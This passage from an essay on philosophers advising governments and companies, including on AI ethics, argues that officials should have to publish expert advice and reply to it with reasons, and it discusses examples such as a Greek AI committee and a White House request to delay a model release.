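
Philosophers on a mixed panel may find it easiest to win support for proposals that demand little of anyone. Two philosophers, John Tasioulas of Oxford and Vasso Kindi, served on the Greek prime minister's advisory committee on AI, which recommended an annual summit on AI ethics in Athens (Tasioulas, in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*). The summit may be a good idea, but no company would threaten to withdraw over it.

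### A duty to publish and reply

Governments could also promise to publish the advice they receive and to answer it, with reasons, by a fixed date, which would make it harder to shelve a report quietly. If they published successive drafts and explained major deletions, outsiders could see whether officials had removed a passage because of an argument or a threat. The Commission's footnote on environmental and social well-being is a small example of a useful reply. Because it gave a reason, critics could answer that the law already contains plenty of vague terms, such as "fairness", and that courts manage to apply them.

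The same duty to reply in writing would help philosophers on joint projects with companies. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* describes an ethicist whose team promises to implement his recommendations and then argues them away or ignores them. Under this duty, the team could still reject his recommendations, but it would have to explain why.

A duty to reply can fail in ordinary ways. Officials may answer every recommendation by saying only that they take it seriously, or stop asking for advice that might embarrass them. Members may do their real bargaining by telephone. A government may also give a clear answer and still reject the advice. Thatcher's ministers could have told Williams in one honest paragraph that neither they nor voters wanted a more liberal law. In a democracy that is a legitimate reason to reject a philosopher's advice, though voters who disagreed would then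 know whom to blame.

When a decision is urgent, the reply to the advice would have to come after the decision. For example, within a month of the GPT-5.6 delay, the White House could have published the advice it had received on whether it was entitled to ask for the delay, with security details removed, and said which parts it rejected. The next official with two weeks to decide could then have started from that advice and the White House's response.
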